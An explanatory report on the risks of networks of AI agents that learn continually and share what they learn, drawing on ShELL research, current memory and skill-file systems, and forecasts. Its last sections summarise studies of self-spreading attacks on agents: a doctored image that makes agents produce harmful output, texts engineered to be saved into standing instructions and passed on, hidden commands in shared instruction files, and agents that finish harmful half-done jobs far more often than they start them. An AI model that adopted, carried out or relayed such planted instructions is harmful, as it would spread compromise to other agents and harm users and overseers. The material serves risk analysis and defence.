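# Risks of a worldwide network of AI agents that learn and share what they learn

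## What is a shared-learning network of AI agents?

A shared-learning network is a group of AI agents that keep learning while in use and share what they learn with one another. Small versions run in laboratories. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (2024), Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues argued that the idea could grow into a worldwide network of AI, and that anyone building towards one should take a long-term view of the risks.

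Their clearest example comes from computer security, where many agents might each guard one machine. If one of them meets an attack nobody has seen before and finds a defence that works, it sends that defence to all the others, which can then resist the attack without having met it themselves. The Loughborough University press release *Top computer scientists say the future of artificial intelligence is similar to ...* compared this with the way the immune system protects a body. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the same mechanism can also spread a bad lesson.

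AI agents have already done something a little like this by exchanging messages. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026), a study of online communities of AI agents, describes an agent that found a security hole in a shared instruction file, where an attacker could hide commands for other agents to obey. The agent published an advisory, and within 24 hours another agent had built and shared a tool for checking files. Other agents criticised and improved the approach. These agents shared text and tools, while agents in the network that Soltoggio and colleagues envision could also share the learning itself.

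### Weights, training and forgetting

In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools or a machine. Most current agents run on a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The network produces an output, and the training procedure measures how wrong it is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The developer usually then stops training and releases a frozen model, whose weights do not change during use.

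In continual learning, which many researchers call lifelong learning, an agent keeps learning while in use, and the learning lasts. Old and new skills share the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can ruin an old skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training mostly avoids this because all the examples are available from the start and mixed together, while an agent in use gets them in whatever order they come up.

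Learning new tasks can make a network lose nearly all of an earlier skill. In *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) took networks that had learned to tell 102 kinds of flower apart and taught them more image tasks, one after another. With several established methods, including some designed to prevent forgetting, accuracy on the flowers fell to nearly zero after ten new tasks. Their own design, described below, kept roughly 90% of its best flower accuracy after 101 new tasks.

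### The ShELL proposal

The research programme behind the 2024 paper is called shared experience lifelong learning, or ShELL. It began with DARPA, the US military's research agency, which in 2021 offered up to $1 million per project. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* (2021), the agency wanted teams to start with many identical AI systems, put them into different real-world situations and let each use what the others learned. DARPA named three problems for the teams to solve: what to share and what to ignore, when and how to share it, and where to find the computing power.

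The paper that Soltoggio and 29 co-authors published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2024, with DARPA funding, is a perspective article. It reviews earlier experiments and argues for a direction, and it reports no new large network. Its authors hold that each agent needs four abilities:

1. to combine knowledge from its own experience with knowledge from other agents, and to keep doing so over its lifetime;
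2. to reuse both sorts of knowledge so as to learn new tasks faster;
3. to request particular knowledge from other agents, or send it to them;
4. to organise learning and communication with the others without a central authority.

Each of these has a history in an older branch of machine learning, and ShELL is easy to mistake for one of those branches. The table shows how Soltoggio and colleagues distinguish ShELL from them.

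| Approach | Who learns | Tasks | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | One model, starting from an earlier one | One old task, one new task | Weights or selected examples, from the old task to the new |
| Single-agent continual learning | One agent | Many, one after another | Weights or selected examples, from the agent's past to its present |
| Federated learning | Many devices and a central server | Usually one | Weight updates, from the devices to the server |
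| ShELL | Many agents with no centre | Many, one after another | Several kinds of knowledge, across agents and across tasks |

Federated learning is the method most similar to ShELL. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only updates, not the data itself, to a server that merges them into one shared model. ShELL has no single model. Each agent has its own tasks and tries to improve its own performance, using whatever helps from the other agents. The distinction is not sharp, because researchers have also built federated systems without a server and others that learn tasks in sequence.

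### What the agents pass to one another

The simplest thing for agents to share is data, either the examples they learned from or a small representative selection. An agent that learns by trial and error would share records of each situation, the action it took and the reward that followed. Data needs little processing before it is shared, and an agent of a different design may still be able to use it. But images and similar data take up a lot of bandwidth and memory, and sharing them reduces privacy because the recipient can see them.

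Agents can also share descriptions of their tasks, such as what they are learning, what they can already do and how well. These descriptions help other agents work out whose skills are worth acquiring, but don't transfer the skills themselves.

Weights are more compact than raw data because the sender has already extracted what was learned, and the data can stay where it was. However, weights generally fit only a network of the same design. Agents can save more bandwidth by sending only part of the network, and Ge and colleagues show that this part can be very small. Their agents all carry the same frozen core of 22.9 million weights. For each new task, an agent learns a final layer plus one adjustment number for each of the core's roughly 22,000 neurons. It sends these to every other agent in a package with a statistical summary of the task's images. Receiving agents store the package and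 use the summary to recognise when it applies. The design forgets little because new packages never overwrite old ones, and the errors that do accumulate come from picking the wrong package. Because every agent sends to every other, they all end up identical.

Agents can also share symbols, meaning words, rules or program code. These can carry a great deal in a small message if the agents have a common language. In the system that *ADKO* (2026) describes, agents send short tokens instead of data or models. The tokens record whether an attempt succeeded, how good the result was and sometimes a remark in words, though this compression loses some detail. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents play the computer game Minecraft and pool their lessons in a common store. Every two game days, a separate component merged the written lessons and reconciled contradictions,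 while working code was shared unchanged because rewriting it might break it. A fresh group running on a different model survived better and got further with the store than without it. The store is a memory bank, meaning text or files outside the neural network that agents write to and later read. It changes their behaviour without altering any weights.

Finally, an agent might share a whole learning algorithm that an earlier search had found to be fast for some family of tasks. Of all the options, this one takes the most computing because of that search. Soltoggio and colleagues present it as an extension of existing ideas, and it is the most speculative item on their list. Generally, across these options, the more an agent works out on its own device before sharing, the less it has to send.

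### Requests, broadcasts and hubs

Networks also differ in when agents share what they learn. Ge and colleagues use broadcasting, in which an agent sends each new skill to every other agent as soon as it has learned it, so no agent has to know what to ask for. In a large network, though, broadcasting can overwhelm agents with material they do not need or already have. Agents can instead request help when they find a gap in their knowledge. This saves bandwidth, but an agent needs a way to describe the gap and may never hear of useful things it did not think to request.

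*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis, Soltoggio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents ask each other for what they have learned. The agents share a frozen network, and each learns a mask, a pattern that selects which parts of the network to use for its task. An agent that needs help sends the others a numerical fingerprint of its task, and they reply with their own fingerprints and scores. It then requests masks only from agents whose fingerprint is similar enough (above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1) and whose score is higher than its own. An agent with a score of *r*, between 0 and 1, initially gives its own mask a weight of 0.5 + 0.5*r* and divides the rest among the borrowed masks. The borrowed masks therefore start with at most half of the total weight, and their share is larger when the agent's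 own score is lower. Further training adjusts the weights.

On 28 navigation tasks with very rare rewards, isolated agents failed at 18 on average and sharing agents at 2. The sharing agents did better because those with easy versions of a task passed on skills that made the hard versions learnable. On another set of 14 tasks, sharing mostly sped up learning. The final scores were close, 11.67 with sharing and 10.78 without, but the sharing agents reached three-quarters of the maximum in 119 rounds of training, while the isolated ones took 291. Sharing also works better when it is selective. When Nath and colleagues removed the similarity test on the 28 tasks, the total score dropped from 26.0 to 20.1.

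The network can run without a fixed schedule. Soltoggio told TNW in *Scientists think ‘collective AI’ will resemble Star Trek’s Borg* (2024) that a new agent can join by connecting to one existing member, which passes on the addresses of the rest, and that agents can leave at any time.

Making the network large is harder. If every agent has a direct link to every other, a thousand agents have about half a million links, and a million agents have about 500 billion. Nath and colleagues concede that linking all agents to each other limits how far their own system can grow. Agents also have to find out which other agents know what. Soltoggio and colleagues therefore expect that even a decentralised network might need hubs, just as the Internet has no centre but relies on search engines and large data centres. They cite a medical-imaging system in which some nodes collect knowledge from their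 local group and pass it on.

A hub makes the network easier to search, but if the hub fails, the network can fail with it. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), the call for a newer programme on AI collectives, treats a central coordinator as a bottleneck and a "catastrophic single point of failure". CollEdge, a European project described in CORDIS (the European Commission's database of research projects), raises a similar objection to central servers and aims for devices that learn continually and share directly. Decentralisation is a matter of degree, and *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) notes that even in federated learning without a server, network structure strongly affects how fast the devices come to agree and how robust the result is.

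### What the authors hope for

Soltoggio and colleagues expect such a network to learn faster, because many agents would search at once and could all learn from one agent's serious mistake. They expect it to survive losses, since if some agents disappeared, only part of the knowledge would be lost, and new agents could learn the rest from the survivors. They also hope it would save energy. They cite a figure of more than $100 million for the cost of training GPT-4, and a model that could learn one country's laws or a new scientific result from another model would need less retraining. The applications they suggest range from medicine tailored to each patient to Mars rovers, which cannot wait for instructions from Earth.

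The results above give some experimental support for the speed, but the rest is largely expectation. It also depends on the stated assumption that the agents do not share in order to deceive or undermine one another.

### The warning

Near the end of the paper, they relax that assumption. They write that a collective of ShELL agents could give rise to a worldwide network of AI, so it is essential to take a long-term view of the risks, and they list two.

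One risk is "Malicious attacks or errors". Knowledge from another agent might be wrong or deliberately deceptive. People have always had this problem with information, but agents share it quickly and automatically, so the consequences could be worse. The paper advises agents to rely on trusted peers and to test knowledge before using it, and adds that it may be unclear who is responsible in a network nobody governs.

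The other risk, under the heading "Fast and autonomous knowledge sharing", is that an agent might acquire an unethical or illicit capability and spread it before any human could step in. Deleting the knowledge from some agents, or shutting them down, might not be enough once others had it, and learning may be difficult to reverse even within a single agent. The paper's counterargument is that independent agents with different goals are safer than a few large, centralised models.

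Both items are arguments, and the paper contains no experiment in which a harmful skill spreads. But Nath and colleagues, who did build a working system, end with a similar worry that flawed or misaligned skills may spread rapidly.

The 2024 paper does not define "long-term" or attach dates to it. The two risks it describes are mostly about speed, but a longer view adds at least two concerns. The first is slow accumulation. In the system of Nath and colleagues, an agent folds the masks it has previously borrowed into its own before it takes on new ones, so what it lends next is already a mixture. An error too small to notice in one exchange, or a slight shift in what the agents pursue, could spread a long way like this. The second concern is irreversibility. A mistake that has entered the learning of a million agents may be permanent, so waiting to see how things turn out is a much worse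 plan than it would be if people could undo the mistake a week later.

The third answer is that some early choices will be hard to change later. In 2024 Soltoggio and colleagues found no unified method for deciding what agents should send and when, and they thought that widespread sharing would need common standards, perhaps even a common language. Somebody will have to choose these standards, along with the hubs and any frozen core that the agents have in common. Nath and colleagues suspect that such a core could restrict which agents can share and how far their skills can develop in the long run. Replacing the core is quick with a dozen agents in a laboratory, but it would be much harder with millions in service, because every skill they had exchanged would depend on it.

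## How does it differ from today's models, and how much of it exists?

Most AI models in use in 2026 are frozen, and the developer runs many copies of each. If one copy encounters a new problem, the other copies don't change, and that copy retains nothing from it once the task is over. A memory bank reduces this limitation a little, and a shared-learning network would reduce it much more, as the table shows.

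| | Frozen model | Frozen model with a memory bank | Shared-learning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it learn? | Before release | Before release, plus notes taken in use | Before release and all through use |
| What changes in use? | Nothing that lasts | Stored text or files | Weights or other learned material inside each agent |
| Who receives a lesson? | Nobody, until the developer trains a new version | Every agent that reads the same bank | Any agent that requests it or gets it in a broadcast |
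| How fast? | Usually months | As soon as another agent reads the note | Seconds to hours, depending on how much the agents send and how much further training it needs |
| Does the tested version stay in use? | Yes | The weights do, but the notes change behaviour | No |

On the last row, Soltoggio and colleagues point out that developers normally test a model between training and release, but a lifelong learner also needs testing during use.

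A frozen model can still look as if it is learning. It works from text called its context, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and any files someone has given it. If the context contains a few worked examples, the model will often handle the next case the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights don't change, and the effect ends with the conversation unless another program, such as a simple memory bank, saves the text and puts it back into the context next time.

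Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, define learning in a group broadly enough to cover all of this. In their definition, agent *i* has an internal state *h*ᵢ. At each step it receives some information *d*ᵢ from the other agents and makes an observation *e*ᵢ of its surroundings, and a learning function turns the two into a new state:

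*h*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ(*t*+1), *d*ᵢ(*t*+1))

What each agent receives depends on the states of all the agents one step earlier, so a change in one agent can come back to it through the others.

The definition leaves open where an agent keeps its state, but the long-term risks depend a lot on the location. State stored in the context may be gone within the hour. State stored in a file lasts until someone deletes it, and people can read it. State stored in the weights also lasts, but people can't simply read it.

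### Hinton's argument about bandwidth

The best-known argument that shared learning would be powerful comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He argues that what a person knows depends on the wiring of one brain and dies with it. To pass it on, a teacher has to produce sentences and a student has to adjust until they can produce something similar, which Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls "a slow and painful process". A digital model is not tied to one machine, so the same weights can run on thousands of computers.

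Identical copies can therefore divide up the learning. Suppose *n* copies all start with the same weights *w*. Copy *i* studies its own data and works out the change Δᵢ that it would like to make. The copies then exchange these changes, and each of them moves to the same new weights:

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

Now they are identical again, and each has learned something from all *n* sets of data. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

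In the interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* (CEOInterviews), Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. Computers often store each connection's weight as a 16-bit number, which brings the total to 10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. A sentence carries roughly 100 bits, so one exchange is as large as 160 billion sentences. A person speaking at a typical 39 bits per second would need about 13,000 years to say that much.

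The size of the exchange depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on what the copies have learned, so sending 160 billion times as many bits doesn't mean that the copies learn 160 billion times as much. A full set of weight changes would still take 1.6 × 10¹³ bits if each copy had learned only a single telephone number. A listener can also learn more from the sentence than its 100 bits suggest, because she can combine it with what she already knows. For example, a driver who hears that the bridge is closed can work out a new route from her knowledge of the roads.

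A better measure is how much sooner the receiver can do something useful. In the experiments by Nath and colleagues described earlier, sharing agents reached the same score about 2.4 times as fast as isolated ones on one set of tasks. That is a real but more modest gain. It comes from small agents on simple tasks, so it isn't a reliable forecast for large models either.

Bandwidth also limits what agents can share. Sending two terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. Data centres have much faster links, but the phones and robots that Soltoggio and colleagues have in mind do not. Agents can avoid the problem by sending less data. In the system of Ge and colleagues, an agent sends about 22,000 adjustment numbers for each task, along with a final layer and a summary of the images. At 16 bits each, the adjustment numbers would come to about 350,000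 bits, which the same connection carries in less than a thousandth of a second. Soltoggio and colleagues note that something similar is possible with large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Developers already adapt these by training a small set of extra weights, and agents that run on the same model could share these sets.

Averaging works, however, only if the models match, so that a given weight has the same function in every copy. Otherwise one model has to learn from the other's outputs, though machines can produce these examples far faster than people can. A million agents running one company's model could therefore share weights directly, while agents from rival companies would mostly have to share text, code or data.

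The Korean opinion article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), published in OhmyNews, argues that Hinton gives the public the wrong picture. Today's language models do not learn in real time. They learn mostly while the developer prepares a new version. Users think otherwise because the system stores their earlier conversations and feeds them back into the model. The article adds that updates from copies on different servers might push the same weight in opposite directions.

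The objection about real-time learning is correct. The averaging that Hinton describes happens during training, under the developer's control, and stops before the public gets the model. It shows that the mechanism works, but not that copies already in use are teaching one another. The objection about conflicting changes is weaker, since ordinary training averages conflicting changes all the time. Conflicts become a serious problem when the copies do very different work, because the average may then suit none of them. Federated learning already has this problem when data differ from place to place.

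### What exists in 2026

Several pieces of the ShELL design are in everyday use, most of them as text. Some chat assistants save notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. The assistant seems to know the user better over time, although its weights are the same for everyone. The notes about one user normally don't help anyone else.

Coding agents share more of what they learn. Many software projects now contain instruction files and "skill" files, which tell an agent how to do a particular job. An agent that discovers an awkward setup step can add a line about it, and every agent that later opens the project will find that line. Agents can also learn from the code itself by studying how earlier agents solved similar problems. This is a kind of shared learning, but it is easy to underrate because it looks like ordinary documentation.

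Some companies use what they learn from users to update a model's weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described how it retrains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on people's responses to its suggestions. One programmer's reactions can therefore improve the suggestions another programmer sees, but only after the company collects the responses, trains the model and releases a new version. Tab's weights don't change between releases. The more often a company releases a new version, the less time it has to test each one, so frequent retraining already slightly resembles continual learning.

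Soltoggio and colleagues note that companies also use federated learning, partly to comply with privacy rules. A research prototype, *CollectiveFL*, works without the usual central server. Each device takes knowledge from several neighbours whose models reach decisions in a similar way, which limits the harm if one neighbour's data are biased. The researchers tested it on 13 public datasets with four model designs.

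Developers have also trained language models on computers in different places, connected over the internet. Each site trains on its own for a while, then exchanges updates with the others. This is the nearest thing to Hinton's averaging outside a single data centre, but it produces only one model, and the sharing stops when training ends.

Here is how these systems, and the European CollEdge project, compare on the four abilities that Soltoggio and colleagues require.

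| System | Combines its own and others' knowledge over its lifetime | Reuses knowledge to learn new tasks faster | Requests or sends particular knowledge | Organises itself without a centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in chat products | Only from one user, as text | A little, through the context | No | No |
| Shared skill files and code | Yes, as text and code | Yes, through the context | Yes | No, it needs a common store |
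| Frequent retraining, as with Tab | Yes, but the company does the combining | Within one kind of task | No | No |
| Federated learning on devices | Yes, usually for one task | Rarely | Rarely | In research systems |
| Training over the internet | Only until release | Only during training | No | In part |
| CollEdge | A stated aim | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | A stated aim |

According to CORDIS, the European project CollEdge is a fellowship for one researcher at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, with a stay at Oxford. The researcher plans to get devices to learn continually and share directly with each other, to tune the computing and the shape of the network together, and to try the result in health care, robots and estimating the state of batteries. CORDIS lists no results from the project.

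The systems with most of the abilities are still in laboratories. They include the masks of Nath and colleagues and PEEPLL, which Tarale (2025) tested on image classification in *Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning*. To avoid forgetting, PEEPLL's agents keep a selection of what they learned earlier and study it again alongside new material. Replacing a simple rule for updating that selection with a better one improved classification by 44% on one standard set of images and 27% on another. Tarale also found that an agent in the group could do better than a lone lifelong learner, even when the lone agent had supervision from its environment. This is encouraging for uses where no one is available to label the data, but classifying images is a much simpler task than running a business or defending a computer network.

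Little of this has left the laboratory, partly because of the hardware it needs. Soltoggio and colleagues explain that a lifelong learner needs extra computing and memory, and has to learn while it is doing its job. A device on a robot can't always hand the learning over to a distant data centre. One AI safety researcher, answering a 2026 survey described below, suggested that AI companies have also held back because they cannot know what users will write, and so could not control what a model that learned from them would become.

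### Moltbook and the problem of telling who taught whom

In 2026 the public could watch large numbers of AI agents exchange ideas on Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages and reply to one another. At first sight, it looks like an early version of the worldwide network that Soltoggio and colleagues warned about.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks because the agents run on language models whose weights do not change when they read a post. The post enters the agent's context and may affect its reply, but the agent keeps nothing from it unless it saves something, for instance as a note or a new skill file. Some agents in online communities evidently do take up useful things from others, as with the security advisory described earlier, but we cannot tell from that case how many agents changed their behaviour, or for how long.

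A person also sets up each agent there, writes its instructions, and can tell it what to post. A striking conversation between two agents might therefore be one between their owners. If a thousand agents take up the same idea, they may have learned it from one another, or their owners may have read about it in the news and passed it on.

A third possibility is that the agents learned the behaviour in training, before they met any other agents. Ferrarotti and colleagues emphasise that language models learn a great deal from human writing about how people behave in groups. An agent that joins an online forum and starts making in-jokes, forming factions or founding a religion could be reproducing what people do on forums, without having learned anything from the agents around it.

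Older experiments did not have this problem. Their agents began with no knowledge and learned by trial, error and reward, so any copying had to come from the experiment. In work from 2021 that Ferrarotti and colleagues review, such agents learned complex skills by watching experts, while agents training alone never acquired them. In other experiments, agents came to copy their most successful neighbours even though no one had built in a tendency to copy. So artificial agents can learn from one another through changes to their weights. It is much harder to show that they have done so on an open network of language models. Ferrarotti and colleagues want researchers to use causal methods, which here would mean comparing agents that saw a message with similar agents that did not. They concede that this is difficult when every agent influences many others.

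Moltbook is therefore good evidence that large numbers of agents can exchange text in public, but rather poor for judging whether they learn from each other. Counts of posts or registered agents don't measure whether agents retained a lesson they read, or whether they passed it on without a person telling them to.

### Is text enough?

People who follow the field disagree about whether today's models lack something important. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), told a conference in September 2025 that the field needs continual learning, "which we don't yet have", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an essay published that October, gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage, the only broad ability on which both scored zero.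 The essay said a breakthrough was needed, though perhaps only an ordinary one, comparable to the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was less hopeful, and counted the lack of continual learning among several faults in agents that would take about a decade to fix.

Others think that written notes are enough, without training the model's weights. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in February 2026 that he expected skill files and long contexts to solve most of the problem within the year. He argued that developers release a better model every few months, so anyone who has trained their own lessons into the weights must either retrain or stay a version behind. Notes carry over to the new model at once. The policy analyst Dean Ball changed his mind after working with the coding agents of early 2026. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complicated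 project, it would look through his older projects, find a problem he had had with the same tool two months before, and plan around it. He saw no reason not to call that learning on the job.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree largely about what a written note can hold. Notes work very well for facts and procedures but much less well for skilled judgement, which experts often cannot put into words. Language models also become less reliable when their context is full of interrelated details, so ten thousand lessons are not ten times as useful as one thousand. But a great deal of ordinary work depends on facts and procedures, and agents could learn a great deal from text before these limits began to matter.

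The economist Samuel Hammond has suggested a middle course, in which an agent uses its context as short-term memory and periodically compresses it into a small change to the weights. The developer could check the altered model before redeploying it. If developers take this route, it will become hard to distinguish a memory bank from a learning network.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of the date vary. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 as his median estimate for when AI will learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any kind of office work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research, put the chance of this at 50% by the end of 2028.

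A small 2026 survey asked AI safety researchers about effective continual learners, meaning agents that learn efficiently and lastingly without losing their existing abilities. Five of the seven respondents put the chance that such agents would be widespread within three years below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. Four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do, on its own, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The two results are compatible, since transformative AI may itself be more than three years away.

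These numbers are very weak evidence. Only nine people's answers appear in the results, all from one small research community, and the organisers call the survey fairly low-effort. If two people had answered differently, the majority on the three-year question would have been reversed. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

The respondents' comments are more useful than their percentages. One gave a 40% chance of widespread use within three years, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected the full system to take 10 to 15 years. A third suspected that it might be much closer than was assumed in the survey, because the agents that AI companies use internally may already share a lot through their code and skill files.

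## How would an error or an attack spread?

Suppose one of the security agents described earlier wrongly decides that a harmless program is an attack. It learns to block the program and shares the lesson with all the others, and soon the program stops working on every machine they guard. An attacker could cause the same result deliberately by teaching one agent something false, which the network would then spread. Soltoggio and colleagues list both cases as one risk, but accidental errors and planted falsehoods spread differently, and a defence against one can fail against the other.

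### Honest errors and planted falsehoods

When agents pass lessons on in words, each may leave something out or get it slightly wrong, and the next agent works from the damaged version. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, measured this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After every rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 marked the answers. About 96% of the answers were right at the start, and under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

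That is a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, too small to alarm anyone who checked only one rewrite. The figure isn't a forecast, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and some of the styles lend themselves to omissions. The score also treats missing and false facts alike, although false ones are usually more dangerous. But small losses would still add up with a better model, only more slowly.

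Some errors grow as they spread. An agent that blocks a harmless program may record it as another attack stopped, and any agent that learns from those records will find more and more evidence for the mistake. Whether a bias grows also depends on which agents influence which. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly agents that judge other agents' work pass on their preferences, such as a liking for answers that cite evidence. When all the agents used the same family of model, the strength of each link was 0.14 to 0.30, though these figures come from only two runs. At 0.30, less than 3% of a preference would remain after three links. Among three different models, the links were even weaker, yet the preferences grew because the agents influenced one another in a circle. Links that weak can't amplify a preference alone, so the growth presumably also depends on how much of its earlier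 preference each agent keeps.

An attacker can choose a falsehood that spreads well. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used automated trial and selection to find texts that agents would adopt and pass on. The agents met in pairs, and the researchers wiped the conversation after each meeting, so only what an agent had saved in its files survived. Over up to ten meetings in a row, many of the texts kept spreading, but their content softened into something the agents accepted more easily. Texts that demanded exact copying changed much less. Retelling therefore damages a true report but gives little protection against a text designed to survive it.

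Agents that share weights send copies of what they learned rather than retelling it. In the system of Ge and colleagues, every agent stores the sender's package unchanged, so an error would arrive intact whether it was accidental or planted.

### A model borrowed from epidemics

The simplest way to estimate the speed of spread comes from the study of disease. Let *I* be the share of agents that a bad lesson has affected, *b* the rate at which an affected agent passes it on, and *g* the rate at which people or software detect and repair affected agents. Then

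d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*) − *gI*

The first term represents new cases, and the second represents repairs. The first term contains 1 − *I* because passing the lesson to an agent that already has it changes nothing.

In a network of a million agents, with one affected at the start, *b* = 1 per hour and no repair, the ratio of affected to unaffected agents grows as e*ᵗ*, and half the network is affected after ln(999,999) ≈ 13.8 hours. About halfway through that time, at seven hours, the lesson has reached only about 1,000 agents, or one in a thousand, and someone who inspected a hundred agents at random would probably find nothing wrong. A network of a billion agents would need only about seven more hours for half its agents to be affected.

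Now let *g* = 0.1 per hour, so that an affected agent stays affected for ten hours on average. This delays the halfway point by less than two hours, to about 15.5 hours. Because repaired agents can pick the lesson up again, the network settles with 1 − *g*/*b* = 90% of its agents affected.

The lesson stops spreading only if agents pass it on more slowly than others repair it. A filter that stops a fraction *f* of bad items reduces *b* to *b*(1 − *f*), so the condition becomes *b*(1 − *f*) < *g*. With these numbers, the filter must stop more than 90% of bad items. The table shows the effect of weaker and stronger filters.

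| Bad items stopped | Time until 1% of agents are affected | Share affected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 90% |
| 50% | 23 hours | 80% |
| 80% | About 4 days | 50% |
| 95% | Never | 0% |

A filter is still useful even if it blocks too few bad items to stop the spread. Blocking 80% of them lengthens the time the spread takes from ten hours to four days, which may give people enough time to notice and step in.

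The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, whereas real networks have hubs and separate groups. It ignores chance, although at these rates a single affected agent has about a 10% chance of being repaired before the lesson takes hold anywhere. It treats agents as either affected or not, although an agent that blends borrowed skills can be partly affected. It keeps the repair rate constant, although people who discover a serious fault will usually look harder for other cases of it. It also assumes that agents pass lessons to one another a few at a time. If they broadcast each lesson to everyone, as the agents of Ge and colleagues do, a bad lesson reaches every agent in a single step.

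### Experiments on agents that exchange messages

In the first large demonstration, *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that handles text and images. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and sent it to the other, which kept it. The researchers had altered one picture so that agents would tend to choose it and would produce harmful output on seeing it. Within 27 to 31 rounds, it had affected almost all the agents in the largest run. According to the paper's description of the method, this run began with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computation, although a caption describes one starting agent. By the paper's equation, which has the same form as the one above, starting from one agent would add about 14 rounds.

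Agents in that simulation recovered by accident, when newer pictures pushed the altered one out of a full album. In one set of runs with 256 agents, 78% were producing the harmful output at round 16 when albums held ten pictures, compared with 54% when they held two. Designers of lifelong learners try to prevent forgetting, so their agents would lose the protection it gave here.

Newer studies use better models and ordinary text. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects that about 95% of agents would end up affected even if they all ran on the most resistant model tested, on which 40% of attempts succeeded. Nobody observed an outbreak of that size. The projection assumes that in each cycle, every agent contacts five others and clean-up restores 5% of affected agents. On those assumptions, a filter would have to stop 97.5% of attempts to prevent an outbreak.

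Measured spread has been slower. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents affected early in a run passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. A filter would need to stop only about a quarter to a half of transmissions to bring that below one. But the runs lasted about 50 time steps, and agents in service for months would have more chances to pass something on. The spread was also very uneven. Among agents affected by step 30, 43% passed the attack to nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of the further cases. Some of the biggest spreaders were the agents whose work the others read most, so checking the output of a few popular agents could prevent a large share of the spread. The hubs that Soltoggio and colleagues expect in a large network would be obvious places to start checking.

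An error or attack also needs a first case before it can spread, and in a large network even very rare mistakes will happen somewhere. If each decision has a probability *p* of going badly wrong, the probability of at least one mistake in *M* independent decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴹ*. If *p* is one in a million, a million decisions carry a 63% chance of at least one mistake. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that agents which rarely start something harmful may still join in readily when another agent has started it. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, they gave agents 20 simulated jobs. On normal work, the four main models tested carried out the harmful action in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers handed over the same jobs half done, with a harmful step already prepared by another model, and told the agents to continue, the models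 carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases. A direct request for the same action succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often.

So a good record when working alone is a poor guide to how an agent treats work that it inherits. However, each model attempted each job only once. The experiment also stopped at the first handover, so it doesn't show a self-sustaining outbreak.

Papadopoulos and colleagues followed longer chains and found that how often an agent passed the text on depended heavily on where it stored it. Some agents wrote the text into their standing instructions, which the software loads at the start of every session, and these passed it on in 55% of later meetings. Agents that saved it in some other file passed it on in only 17%, and most of their failures came from never bringing it up. At 55%, two meetings per agent are enough for the number of agents carrying the text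 to grow. Like standing instructions, learning stored in weights is present whenever the agent runs. This suggests that bad lessons could be more persistent in a shared-learning network than in a memory bank, although the experiment did not test it.

The same study also found, reassuringly, that harmful texts spread less well than harmless ones. In the paired meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the tested texts that told agents to carry out an action, though GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A harmless text about the welfare of AI systems did spread among Sonnet agents in a separate experiment with small teams. In the researchers' local copy of Moltbook, the agents distrusted what they read and unrelated posts diluted the message. Only a version that relied partly on an ordinary computer virus spread moderately well. In records from the real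 Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to start something similar but no sign of great success. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, which seems a fair reading of their evidence.

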